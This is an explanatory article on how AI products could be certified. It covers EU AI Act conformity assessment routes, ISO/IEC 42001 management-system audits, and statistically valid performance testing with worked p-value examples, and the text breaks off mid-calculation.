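# Certifying AI products: what a certificate would need to test, and how auditors are trained to judge it

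## Audits, tests and certificates, and where the law requires them

An AI certificate is a statement by an independent body that an AI product, or the company or person behind it, meets published requirements. Buyers want certificates because they can rarely examine an AI system themselves, and regulators want them because no government office could inspect every product before it goes on sale. Certification is far older than AI. Lifts, toys and medical devices reach the European market under similar rules, and some of the companies that now offer to certify AI already certify such products.

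Established certification practice is hard to apply to AI because engineers have not agreed on how to measure a system's fairness or robustness, or on what level to require, as they have for the load a lift cable must bear. Kuch and Kirmes conclude in *AI Certification* that the procedures for issuing AI certificates largely exist, but that many of the measurable quantities and pass marks they depend on do not. Both work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, so they have an interest in judging the procedures favourably. Their criticism of the missing measurements deserves more weight because it goes against that interest.

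### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Certifiers take their terms from the ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The broadest term is conformity assessment, which means showing that something, such as a product, an organisation, a dataset or a person, fulfils specified requirements. There are several ways to do this.

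A test measures a property by a fixed procedure. For example, a laboratory might run ten thousand pairs of photographs through a face-recognition program and count how often it matches two strangers. An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and checks individual files to see whether a company follows its own procedures. Inspection means examining the thing itself or its documents to judge whether it meets the requirements. In a certificate, an independent body formally states the conclusion it draws from this work, for a stated scope and period.

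Who carries out the assessment also matters. In a first-party assessment, the company that makes the product assesses it. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with an interest in using it does. In a third-party assessment, an independent body does, and Kuch and Kirmes reserve the word "certification" for assessments by accredited bodies of this kind. A developer that tests its own model and publishes the score has made only a declaration, even if it used the same test as an outside laboratory would. Third-party independence is limited, because certification bodies are mostly private companies under contract to the firms they assess, an arrangement that legal scholars have criticised.

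Certificates for products, management systems and people are easily confused. A body working under ISO/IEC 17065 certifies that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. A body working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 certifies management systems, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which a company controls an activity. For AI, these are usually assessed against ISO/IEC 42001. A company can hold a management certificate and still sell a poor product, since the certificate doesn't require anyone to have tested the product. A body working under ISO/IEC 17024 certifies people, such as auditors who have passed an examination. All three standards set rules for the certifying body but contain no requirements for an AI system, so those must come from another source.

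Accreditation is how certifiers are themselves checked. Under EU law, each member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses whether a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial for a specific activity, and then monitors it. Accreditation serves trade as well as safety. If authorities in one country can rely on results from another, exporters don't have to pay for the same assessment twice, and World Trade Organization rules encourage this. Two accredited laboratories that test the same system should therefore get the same result. This is why Kuch and Kirmes distinguish a developer's own testing from testing for a certificate. A developer can use whatever metric helps it improve the product, but a certifier needs one that a recognised standards organisation has agreed and that works across many different systems.

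### One product, from standard to surveillance

Suppose a company sells software that searches stadium camera footage for people the club has banned. Certifying it starts with a standard, in which a committee sets out the requirements and, ideally, how to measure them, including how to count missed faces and false alarms, and in what light and at what distance from the camera to test. A scheme owner then turns the standard into a certification scheme, following the pattern in ISO/IEC 17067. The scheme specifies what the certifier will assess, the methods and pass marks it will use, and how long the certificate lasts.

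Next, a certification body seeks accreditation for this kind of work. At least two large firms have done so for biometric AI, which identifies or classifies people by their bodies or behaviour. On 24 March 2026, BSI, the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council (BSI, 2026). DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, announced one from the same council and described itself as the first.

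The software company now applies, and the certification body decides case by case how to evaluate the software. It may inspect the training data, audit the company, and send the software to a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. The French firm CLR Labs holds this accreditation for work that includes biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*. A reviewer who took no part in the evaluation then examines the file, and the certification body decides whether to grant the certificate.

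After issuing a certificate, the certifier carries out surveillance: it audits or tests again at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 17000 ties the need for surveillance to objects that change over time. Software that its maker retrains every few months is a clear example.

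No standards committee has fixed how large a gap in error rates between, say, ethnic groups a face-recognition system like the stadium software may show. Each scheme owner has to choose a figure, so two schemes could certify the same product to quite different levels. BSI nevertheless launched several schemes in October 2026, covering high-risk biometrics, product risk management and the performance of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

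### Why nobody can read the answer off the code

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a reviewer can in principle trace why an input leads to an output. The stadium software uses machine learning instead. Its developers collect many labelled photographs and set up a model, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the parameters are arbitrary and the output is useless. A training procedure feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers then run the model on photographs they kept out of training, called the test set, because a model can score well on the training photographs merely by having stored them.

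The finished code describes only the calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. The parameters determine which faces the software matches and which it misses, and a single parameter seldom has a meaning that a reader could look up. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives this as a reason to regulate, since people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision and so may struggle to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant. Testers can run the software on examples and count errors, but good results are evidence only about similar inputs.

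Kuch and Kirmes argue that a certifier can assess a "white-box" system, such as one that follows hand-written expert rules, directly and with some certainty. For a "black-box" system, such as a deep neural network, they say the certifier has to rely on indirect evidence about how the company manages the system and what monitoring finds once it is in use. Jacobs and colleagues, also from DAkkS, go further and argue that a one-time examination of a black-box or continuously learning product is inconclusive unless someone also assesses the organisation behind it. They base this on the nature of the technology and offer no experiment that compares the two kinds of assessment.

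### The two routes in Article 43

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and reserves its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, the only ones that need a conformity assessment. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that must already be assessed by an outside body under older EU product law. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it plays only a minor part in decisions, for instance by performing a narrow procedural task.

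Article 43 then sets out who does the assessment. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation without outside involvement. Under Annex VII, the assessment is done by a notified body, which is a conformity assessment body that a member state has designated and reported to the Commission. The notified body audits the quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and can test the AI system itself. Afterwards, it monitors the management system. Where the law requires a notified body, the provider needs its approval before affixing the CE marking required for the EU market.

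| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition (Annex III, point 1) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law names, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
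| AI in products under Annex I, Section B, such as vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the product's own law names, once it contains AI requirements | 2 August 2028 for machinery; no common date for the rest |

Harmonised standards are European standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of conformity. Common specifications are the Commission's substitute where there are no such standards. Separate rules cover biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

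As the table shows, the law rarely requires outside assessment. A program that sorts job applications or scores school examinations is high-risk, yet its provider may approve it without an outside assessor. Among stand-alone uses, only biometrics can require a notified body. Internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, is also done only once unless a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. Jacobs and colleagues observe that Annex VI has no equivalent of the continuing surveillance in Annex VII.

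The rules are more complicated for AI inside products, because Article 43 relies on the assessment procedure in each product's own law. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these laws and found that each of the EU's eight standard assessment procedures applies to some product. Several of these procedures don't include an audit of the manufacturer's quality management. A notified body could therefore examine the technical documentation of an AI safety component without asking how the manufacturer would notice the component malfunctioning in use.

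The classification rules have a second gap. If the law covering a product waives outside assessment, the AI in it is not classified as high-risk, and none of the high-risk requirements apply. This gap covers most custom-made medical devices, including some that medical device law places in its highest risk class.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, moved them to the dates in the table. It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The lawmakers said they moved the dates because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

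In practice, the delay extends past the new dates, because a system already on the market when its duties begin stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before then extends this exemption to all later units of the same type and model. The maker of the stadium software could sell a first copy in November 2027 and keep selling that design without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

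The amended Article 43 closes one of the gaps that Jacobs and colleagues found. The Commission's original proposal added an audit of quality management for AI in products but dropped the examination of technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would reverse the old weakness, since in some cases a notified body could then assess the organisation without ever examining the AI system. The final text requires both, along with surveillance. The gap for custom-made medical devices remains. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

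Some manufacturers can still avoid using a notified body. If a product's own law lets them assess it themselves after applying harmonised standards, they may still do so when the product contains AI, provided they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI system.

Other changes aim to get more notified bodies designated. A body seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can go through a single application and assessment, but only if the product law provides for such a procedure. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. When a developer builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any compulsory third-party assessment and assigns the work to notified bodies. There are exceptions, including AI in products with their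 own safety laws.

A transitional rule also lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, provided that the authorities checked them against the AI Act's core rules on independence and competence when notifying them under the product law. How long this power lasts is not entirely clear. Under the amended article, these bodies must apply for AI Act designation within 18 months of the law's entry into force, by 27 January 2028. The preamble, however, describes the power to assess as lasting 18 months. If so, it would lapse six months before the duties for AI in products begin and would help hardly anyone. Preambles guide the reading of EU law but do not override its articles, so the 18 months is probably only a deadline for applying.

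The European Parliament and Council also added a list of codes, and each notified body may assess only the systems its codes cover. Some codes identify the product law or biometric use. Others identify the underlying technology, with separate entries for systems that process images and video, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". To certify the stadium software, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for images and video.

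### Standards and notified bodies in December 2026

A European standard gains its legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The only known citation for the AI Act is of EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. The European standards organisations published it in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

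So the first standard to arrive covers how a company manages its AI work. Following it does not create a presumption that the AI system itself is accurate, robust or trained on suitable data, because those requirements are in a different part of the Act. The provider of the stadium software may use internal control only after fully applying standards or specifications for the system's own requirements, and a quality management standard does not cover those requirements. Unless more standards or common specifications appear by December 2027, makers of biometric systems will need a notified body. This creates an odd incentive, because each further technical standard brings these companies closer to being able to avoid an outside assessment.

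It is harder to say whether there will be enough notified bodies. Accreditation is the preferred way for a body to prove its competence, and the European association of accreditation bodies has named ISO/IEC 17065 as the standard best suited to Annex VII. An accredited body becomes a notified body only after a national authority designates it and reports it to the Commission, which lists notified bodies in a public database called NANDO. The BSI and DEKRA announcements concern only accreditation, and BSI's is temporary. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* relayed the company's news as that of the first "officially authorized" assessor under the Act, but accreditation alone does not confer that status. It is uncertain how many bodies, if any, hold a notification as of December 2026.

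### Outside the European Union

No other jurisdiction appears to require third-party certification of AI products as a class, though this finding is tentative. Kuch and Kirmes call the EU's law perhaps the most comprehensive. They mention that the United States and China regulate AI in different ways and to different depths, but don't say that either requires certification. The closest requirement may be New York City's, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The law also requires a published summary of the results, but it sets no pass mark, and the auditor issues no certificate. AI inside a medical device or an aircraft still has to go through whatever approval a country requires for that device or aircraft. Otherwise, certification is voluntary, and companies seek it to win public tenders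 or reassure business customers.

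## The case for certifying how a company manages its AI

The best-known voluntary certificate covers how a company manages its AI. A company earns it by meeting ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, calls it "AI's first global trust mark". The certificate's more careful supporters accept that it doesn't show how well a product works, but they argue that the company's conduct is the best thing to examine until certifiers agree on a way to measure AI products.

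### The argument from missing measurements

The argument starts from the lack of agreed measures and pass marks for bias and robustness, which Kuch and Kirmes identify. They add that laboratories may need shared reference datasets, perhaps synthetic ones, to test systems against. Without these, whether a neural network passes could depend on which laboratory the company hired.

An auditor can examine a company's conduct more easily than its model. She can find out whether the maker of the stadium software restricts its use to suitable lighting and camera distances, checks the footage going in, and has a person review each match before a steward acts on it. Kuch and Kirmes argue that controls like these limit the harm a model can do even when nobody can predict its errors. They say a management system fills the measurement gap only indirectly and "to a certain extent", but conclude that management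 certificates are "the only trust anchor available" for black-box systems.

That conclusion goes further than their own overview of assessment methods, which matches each part of an AI system to the activities that can be used to assess it. The last column below applies their scheme to the stadium software.

| Part | Ways to assess it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Audit | How the company approves a new version |
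| Dataset | Inspection, testing | Which groups the training photographs cover |
| AI model | Inspection, validation, testing | How often it matches two strangers |
| Software that users operate | Inspection, testing | The alert a steward sees |
| Hardware | Inspection, testing | The computer that runs the model |
| Whole system | Product certification, with surveillance | All of the above |

Validation here means checking a company's claim, for instance about how reliable the model is. In this scheme, the audit of the company is one contribution to a product certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that issue management certificates, a product certifier may likewise use the management certificate as evidence, to avoid repeating work (ISO, 2025).

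Some of the supposedly missing test methods already exist. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) distinguishes standards that set requirements from procedures for checking them. It lists published procedures for testing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC 24029-2) and of image recognition services (IEEE 3129), and an Indian government standard for rating fairness. A laboratory could therefore test aspects of the stadium software's robustness by a published method today, though the certification scheme would probably have to set the pass mark. Agarwal and Nene still count missing assessment procedures among the main gaps in AI governance. The evidence supports the claim that management certificates are easier to issue consistently than product certificates, because certifiers have an agreed standard to audit against, but not the stronger claim that they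 are the "only trust anchor".

More practically, companies like ISO/IEC 42001 because new techniques don't make it obsolete. It contains no error limits and prescribes no particular kind of model. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that rigid rules such as the EU's struggle to keep pace with the technology, while standards gave his company a structure for managing risk.

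### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit, step by step

The company first sets the scope, meaning the activities its management system covers. The maker of the stadium software could include its face-matching product, or only its programmers' use of AI to write code. The certification body then works out how long the audit should take, starting from the number of people who work on AI at any stage, from designing a system to retiring it. If the company has several offices, the certification body may visit only a sample of them.

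The auditor next reviews the company's documents. The most important is the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it uses. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), an identical national edition of the standard, contains 38 reference controls. One requires a process for recording where data came from, and another requires a way for outsiders to report harm. A company doesn't have to adopt all 38, but it must justify each one it includes or leaves out. The auditor also reads the company's AI policy, risk assessments and internal audit results, and judges whether the company is ready for the main audit.

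In the main audit, the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents describe. She interviews them and samples the controls. For the control on data sources, she might pick three datasets out of forty and trace each back to its supplier. She can't check everything, so she may miss a bad file.

Each failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a major nonconformity, such as holding no internal audits, blocks the certificate until the company corrects it and the certifier verifies the correction. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the company to look for the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and review whether its remedy worked. The certifier then reviews the file and decides whether to grant the certificate, as it would for a product.

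The certification body LL-C (2026) issued a certificate to Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, that illustrates the timetable. Auditdata's statement of applicability dates from 12 March 2026. The auditors finished on site on 2 April, and LL-C granted the certificate a week later. LL-C must do its first surveillance audit by 9 April 2027. The certificate runs until 8 April 2029, and Auditdata will need a renewal audit to keep it after that. It covers the use of AI to support software development and operation, in consulting, and in internal processes. LL-C states on the document that the certificate doesn't authorise Auditdata to label any product.

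### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1. Some certificates are older than these rules, including an accredited one that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in November 2024.

Several rules protect the certifier's independence. The final draft (ISO, 2025) forbids certification bodies from selling their certification clients consulting on the management of AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not do a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may teach public courses if the courses contain only generic, publicly available information. The draft also requires certification bodies to define the knowledge their auditors need for each technical area, such as image recognition.

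The draft requires certifiers to hold insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The cover is for damage caused by breaches of ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO notes that it is not product liability cover. If the stadium software led stewards to eject the wrong person, the cover would not apply to a claim that the product was defective.

### Who holds certificates in 2026

CEPA names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. OpenAI's inclusion is doubtful, because its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists security and privacy certificates but none for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained one since, or CEPA may be mistaken. Oracle has announced a certificate for its American company. Smaller firms hold them too, including Suprema, which makes face-recognition and fingerprint readers for doors.

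Large companies' certificates can cover only a few services. AWS's original certificate covered four: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. That is evidence about how AWS manages its AI, but a customer would still need to know how often Textract misreads a scanned invoice.

Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of certified organisations. NovelVista, a training company, puts the number at about 350 in mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official total. Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from a newly certified Malaysian firm, puts it at fewer than 400. Aventra has a reason to make the group sound small, but both figures suggest that the certificate is still rare. By comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) records 96,709 certificates for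 information security management and nearly 1.5 million for quality management.

The number of certifiers is growing. In January 2026, the United Kingdom's accreditation service made BSI the first body accredited under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001. DQS (2026), another certification company, announced in February that the American board ANAB had accredited it, and ANAB has since accredited BSI too.

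### What it takes to pass on impact assessment

An impact assessment is a written study of what an AI system could do to people. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it must cover the system's intended use, foreseeable misuse, and effects on individuals, groups and society. The company must use the results in its risk assessment, and repeat the study at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025), recommends updating the study from design through to use.

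To check this control at the stadium software company, an auditor would ask for the procedure, including who does the assessment and what triggers a new one, and then for the finished assessment. The standard's guidance suggests that the assessment record predictable failures, the demographic groups the system applies to, and how people can oversee it. She would also look for a link between the assessment and later decisions. For example, if the assessment lists wrongful ejection as a risk, the risk register should list it too, along with a measure to reduce it and a named person responsible. She might also compare the dates of the last retraining and the last assessment.

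The standard requires each company to define which risks are acceptable, so the company has set its own limit for false alarms. Suppose that in tests the software stays within this limit in daylight but exceeds it at evening matches. Under the guidance, the company should then reconsider or manage the problem, which can include changing its performance requirements. The guidance also lets the company document factors that excuse a missed target, and gives poor image resolution as an example.

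So the company raises its limit for evening matches, tells stewards to check identity documents, and has a manager accept the remaining risk. The auditor finds a complete assessment, a documented decision and the right signature. The software still picks out innocent fans every evening, but nobody has falsified anything and she has no grounds to refuse the certificate.

She could object if a law or contract set an error limit and the company's policy did not commit it to meeting that limit. She could also report a nonconformity if stewards never received the instruction to check documents. Otherwise, the only error limit she can apply is the company's own.

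Some companies blur this difference in their advertising. Integral Ad Science's *IAS Achieves ISO 42001:2023 Recertification for AI Management System* (2026) presents the certificate as evidence to customers that the company's use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". Aventra Group tells clients that its certificate lets them skip months of supplier checks. A stadium that followed this advice could buy the software without asking for its error rate. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the certificate more accurately, as an assessment of how an organisation governs AI "rather than how well an individual product performs".

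### Whether good management makes good products

Managing AI well plausibly leads to better AI products. A company that records where its data came from is more likely to notice that the data includes almost no photographs taken at night, and one that assigns responsibility for complaints is more likely to act on them. But no published study appears to compare the AI products of certified and uncertified companies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

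Even if certified companies did better than others, certification might not be the reason, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certificates. Face recognition would be a good place to start studying the effect of certification, since the American standards agency NIST publishes error rates for many vendors' algorithms. A researcher could check whether a vendor's error rates improve more after certification than those of similar uncertified vendors over the same period.

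For now, supporters have to argue from other fields. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics and industry specialists, points to IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical electronic systems. The group says structured risk assessment under that standard has long produced good outcomes, even where engineers could not list every danger in advance. Aircraft software is a similar precedent for relying on process. But IEC 61508 also sets numerical limits on how often a safety function may fail, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent, which weakens the comparison.

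The same working group sees this weakness in AI management standards generally. It says they describe how to make and carry out decisions but give no clear direction on what to aim for, whether safety, efficiency or profit. A well-run company gets better at pursuing its own objectives, which may not include a low false-alarm rate at evening matches. The group wants governments to set the objectives but thinks certifiers can usefully begin with the existing standards.

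Supporters have a better argument, which is that certifying a company's management covers changes made after a product is tested. A laboratory tests one version of the stadium software on one set of footage. Its result is of little use in judging how the software will perform after the club moves its cameras, the company retrains the model, or a customer starts using it to look for shoplifters. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 should be monitoring the software in use, keeping logs and giving outsiders a way to report harm, and an auditor returns each year to check. When one stadium reports a fault, the company has to find out whether others have it too.

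Monitoring only catches errors that come to light. If the software wrongly flags a fan, a steward discovers the mistake when he checks the fan's ticket, but if it misses a banned fan, the fan walks in and nobody records an error. To find out how often this happens, the company has to run a performance test, sending people whose faces are on the list past the cameras and counting how many the software misses. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to decide what to measure and how, but doesn't specify this test or the result the software should achieve. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, similarly criticizes assessments that only examine a company's processes, and wants certificates to be based on measured performance.

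## The case for certifying measured performance

TÜV AUSTRIA and the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz have worked since 2019 on a certificate that depends on how well the finished product performs. They think an AI product should be certified only if it has beaten a pass mark, fixed in advance, on randomly chosen cases from its intended use. They call this functional trustworthiness.

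### The charge of false trust

The group made its sharpest criticism while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) complained that the draft required a huge volume of documents but set no testable level of quality. They wrote that such a procedure "creates the false illusion of trust in insufficiently assessed AI systems".

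The argument for certifying measured performance rests on how unpredictable training is. A small change in the parameters' starting values can lead to a very different model, and nobody can work out beforehand how that model will handle a new input. It may get three or four inputs right and fail on another that lies among them.

Nessler and colleagues compare this to a knife that its makers developed on apples, broccoli and ripe melons. It cuts those well, but it squashes crooked cucumbers and mostly fails outside the kitchen. A buyer would want to know how often it fails on vegetables in an ordinary private kitchen, and someone has to test it on a random selection of them to find out. They say the same reasoning lies behind randomised trials of medicines.

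Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, which was already selling a certificate of this kind and would gain if the law required one. But the complaint about the draft still applies to the final Act. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act requires representative test data but does not define "representative" exactly.

None of them wants to abolish management audits. Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion that performance tests alone could settle the quality of an AI system, and they also want a framework such as ISO/IEC 42001. The group relied more on process in its first audit catalogue than in its later papers. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Winter, Eder and colleagues wrote that an auditor often does better to check that a process exists than to verify that it is correct. So the fairly narrow dispute with supporters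 of management certificates is over whether a certifier may vouch for an AI system without a test result.

### Defining where the product is meant to work

A score of 94% means little until the reader knows which cases the tester used. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore begin with the application domain, the range of conditions and inputs for which the company claims the performance. Their definition has three parts:

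1. The intended use and operating conditions, including how the inputs arise in practice.
2. The technical requirements for the inputs, such as camera settings and image resolution.
3. The procedure for drawing independent test cases, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

For the stadium software, the first part might describe visitors walking through the gates of football grounds, by day and under floodlights. The second would give the camera's height, its resolution and the minimum light level. From these two parts, an informed person can decide whether a particular ground falls within the domain. The third part might be a sampling procedure in which the tester picks matches at random, then gates, then visitors.

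Schweighofer and colleagues use an example from a paint shop to show why the third part matters. An AI system inspects photographs of metal parts and flags scratches in the paint. Of the parts produced, 80% are blue and 20% are red. If the tester picks parts at random, a system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly will score about 80%.

If the tester instead picks equal numbers of red and blue parts, the same system scores 50%. To reach 80% on this sample, a system that is perfect on blue parts must get at least 60% of the red parts right, since the average of 100 and 60 is 80.

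The right choice depends on what the buyer needs to know. A random sample of a factory's parts shows what share of its output the system will misjudge, while a sample with equal numbers of each colour shows whether the system works on both. The system that scored 80% at the first factory would score only 20% at a second factory that paints 80% of its parts red. A certificate that gives the accurate score without the sampling procedure could badly mislead the second factory.

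### Setting the pass mark from the risks

The next step is to set minimum performance requirements, measurable thresholds the system must meet. The company bases the initial figures on the product's purpose and its own legal duties, then tightens them through a risk analysis. According to Nessler and colleagues, a risk manager in ordinary engineering treats the likelihood of a failure as a given. With a trained model, the developers choose the highest likelihood they can accept, and the tester checks whether the model stays below it. If a club can accept at most one wrongful stop per 10,000 visitors, that figure becomes the pass mark for false alarms.

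The choice of metric can matter as much as the threshold. Winter and colleagues describe a test for an illness that affects 100 of 10,000 patients. A model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but detects none of the ill patients. The requirement should instead be based on recall, the share of ill patients the model detects. Some requirements, such as a user being able to intervene in time, are hard to measure, so the auditor has to judge whether the product meets them. Others, including limits on unequal treatment of groups, can be tested by measurement once someone has chosen the metric and the limit.

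It is less clear who should choose the numbers. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the acceptable remaining risk to the developers. Winter and colleagues had auditors check that the requirements were reasonable for the task, which gives an outsider some influence. But the company still largely sets its own pass mark, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. The improvement is that it must commit to the figure before the test. If the stadium software failed at evening matches, its maker couldn't raise the limit and use the same result as proof. The maker could still choose a lenient limit at the start, and unless a law or standard supplies a number, the auditor has only her own judgement to challenge it with.

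### Drawing the test cases after training

Nessler and colleagues insist that the tester draw the cases at random from the domain after training has finished, so that no information about them can have reached the model or its engineers. They reject a fixed official test set. Researchers use such sets to compare training methods, but if a valuable certificate depended on one, nobody could rule out that developers had learned something about its contents.

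Testing on fresh samples conflicts with Kuch and Kirmes's proposal for shared reference datasets, which would let different laboratories reach the same verdict. Fresh samples vary between laboratories, though the statistical test allows for that variation. Shared data would make results easier to compare, but developers would learn more about its contents each time a product was tested on it. Fresh samples seem the better choice for a certificate meant to predict performance in use.

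Nessler and colleagues also dismiss rules on the make-up of training data. A developer may repeat rare cases or invent artificial ones if that improves the product, and even a perfectly balanced training set doesn't guarantee a fair or accurate model. Only tests on the finished model can show what the training achieved.

The group's own practice has been less strict than this. The 2021 catalogue required a field test on new data for products that could cause limited, non-permanent harm. An independent party had to supervise the test only at the two higher levels of risk, which the catalogue did not yet cover, so the developers of any product that qualified for a certificate could run it without an outsider present. Schweighofer and colleagues, writing in 2025, describe tests on data that the developers kept out of training and could not inspect, but don't specify who must collect it. If the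 company gathered its training and test data together, both will have the same gaps.

The cases must also be independent. To find out how often the stadium software misses a banned fan, a tester might send twenty volunteers past the cameras ten times each. That gives 200 walks but only twenty faces, and if the software can't recognise one of those faces, it will probably miss it all ten times. The calculations below would then overstate how much the tester has learned.

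### From a score to a pass

Even a well-drawn sample can, by chance, make a product look better than it is. The tester therefore starts with the null hypothesis that the product is inadequate, and rejects it only if the results would be unlikely if it were true. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the product gets 94 of 100 cases right. The tester calculates how often a product with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well.

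If a product's true accuracy is 90%, its chance of getting exactly k of n cases right is C(n, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are correct. Adding the chances for 94 to 100 correct answers out of 100 gives a p-value of 0.117. Testers usually require a p-value below 0.05, so a product that gets 94 of 100 cases right does not pass, even though it scored four points above the 90% requirement.

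If the product instead gets 188 of 200 right, the score is again 94%, but the p-value falls to 0.032 and the product passes, because luck has less influence on a larger sample. Schweighofer and colleagues calculate that the tester can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is above 88.5% after the smaller test and above 90.4% after the larger one.

The same formula shows what a good product can expect. The table assumes a true accuracy of 94% and a requirement of 90%.

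| Test cases | Correct answers needed to pass | Chance that the product passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 28% |
| 200 | 188 | 58% |
| 500 | 462 | 94% |

An inadequate product has at most a 5% chance of passing at any of these sizes. A company that saves money on test data therefore mostly lowers its own chance of passing, which gives it a sensible incentive to collect enough data.

Requirements for subgroups quickly increase the sample size needed. A random sample of 200 painted parts contains about 40 red ones. To show more than 90% accuracy on red parts alone, the system would have to get all 40 right, because a single error raises the p-value to 0.08.

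### Many tests on one dataset

A 5% risk of a false pass applies to a single test. If a product meets none of 20 requirements and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. This assumes that the tests are independent, which is only roughly true of tests on a shared dataset.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025, so 188 correct answers out of 200 would no longer be enough. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that this becomes too strict with many tests, and mention methods that reject fewer good products.

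How much the 64% matters depends on how the certifier uses the results. It is a serious problem if one lucky pass is enough, such as when a company submits 20 inadequate versions of its software until one passes, or advertises the one property that passed without mentioning the other 19. But if the certificate requires a pass on all 20, an inadequate product has at most a 5% chance of getting it, even without a correction, because it would have to pass by luck on every requirement it doesn't meet. The risk is then that good products will fail. One with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 12% chance of passing them all. Schweighofer and colleagues want to apply the correction across all the requirements, which is stricter than an all-or-nothing certificate needs.

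### Thirty thousand cases without a failure

For dangerous errors, a pass mark of 90% is far too low. Consider the club that accepts fewer than one wrongful stop per 10,000 visitors. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the software would handle a single visitor correctly with probability 0.9999, and n independent visitors in a row with probability 0.9999^n. To rule out that rate at 95% confidence, the tester needs a failure-free run so long that this probability drops to 0.05:

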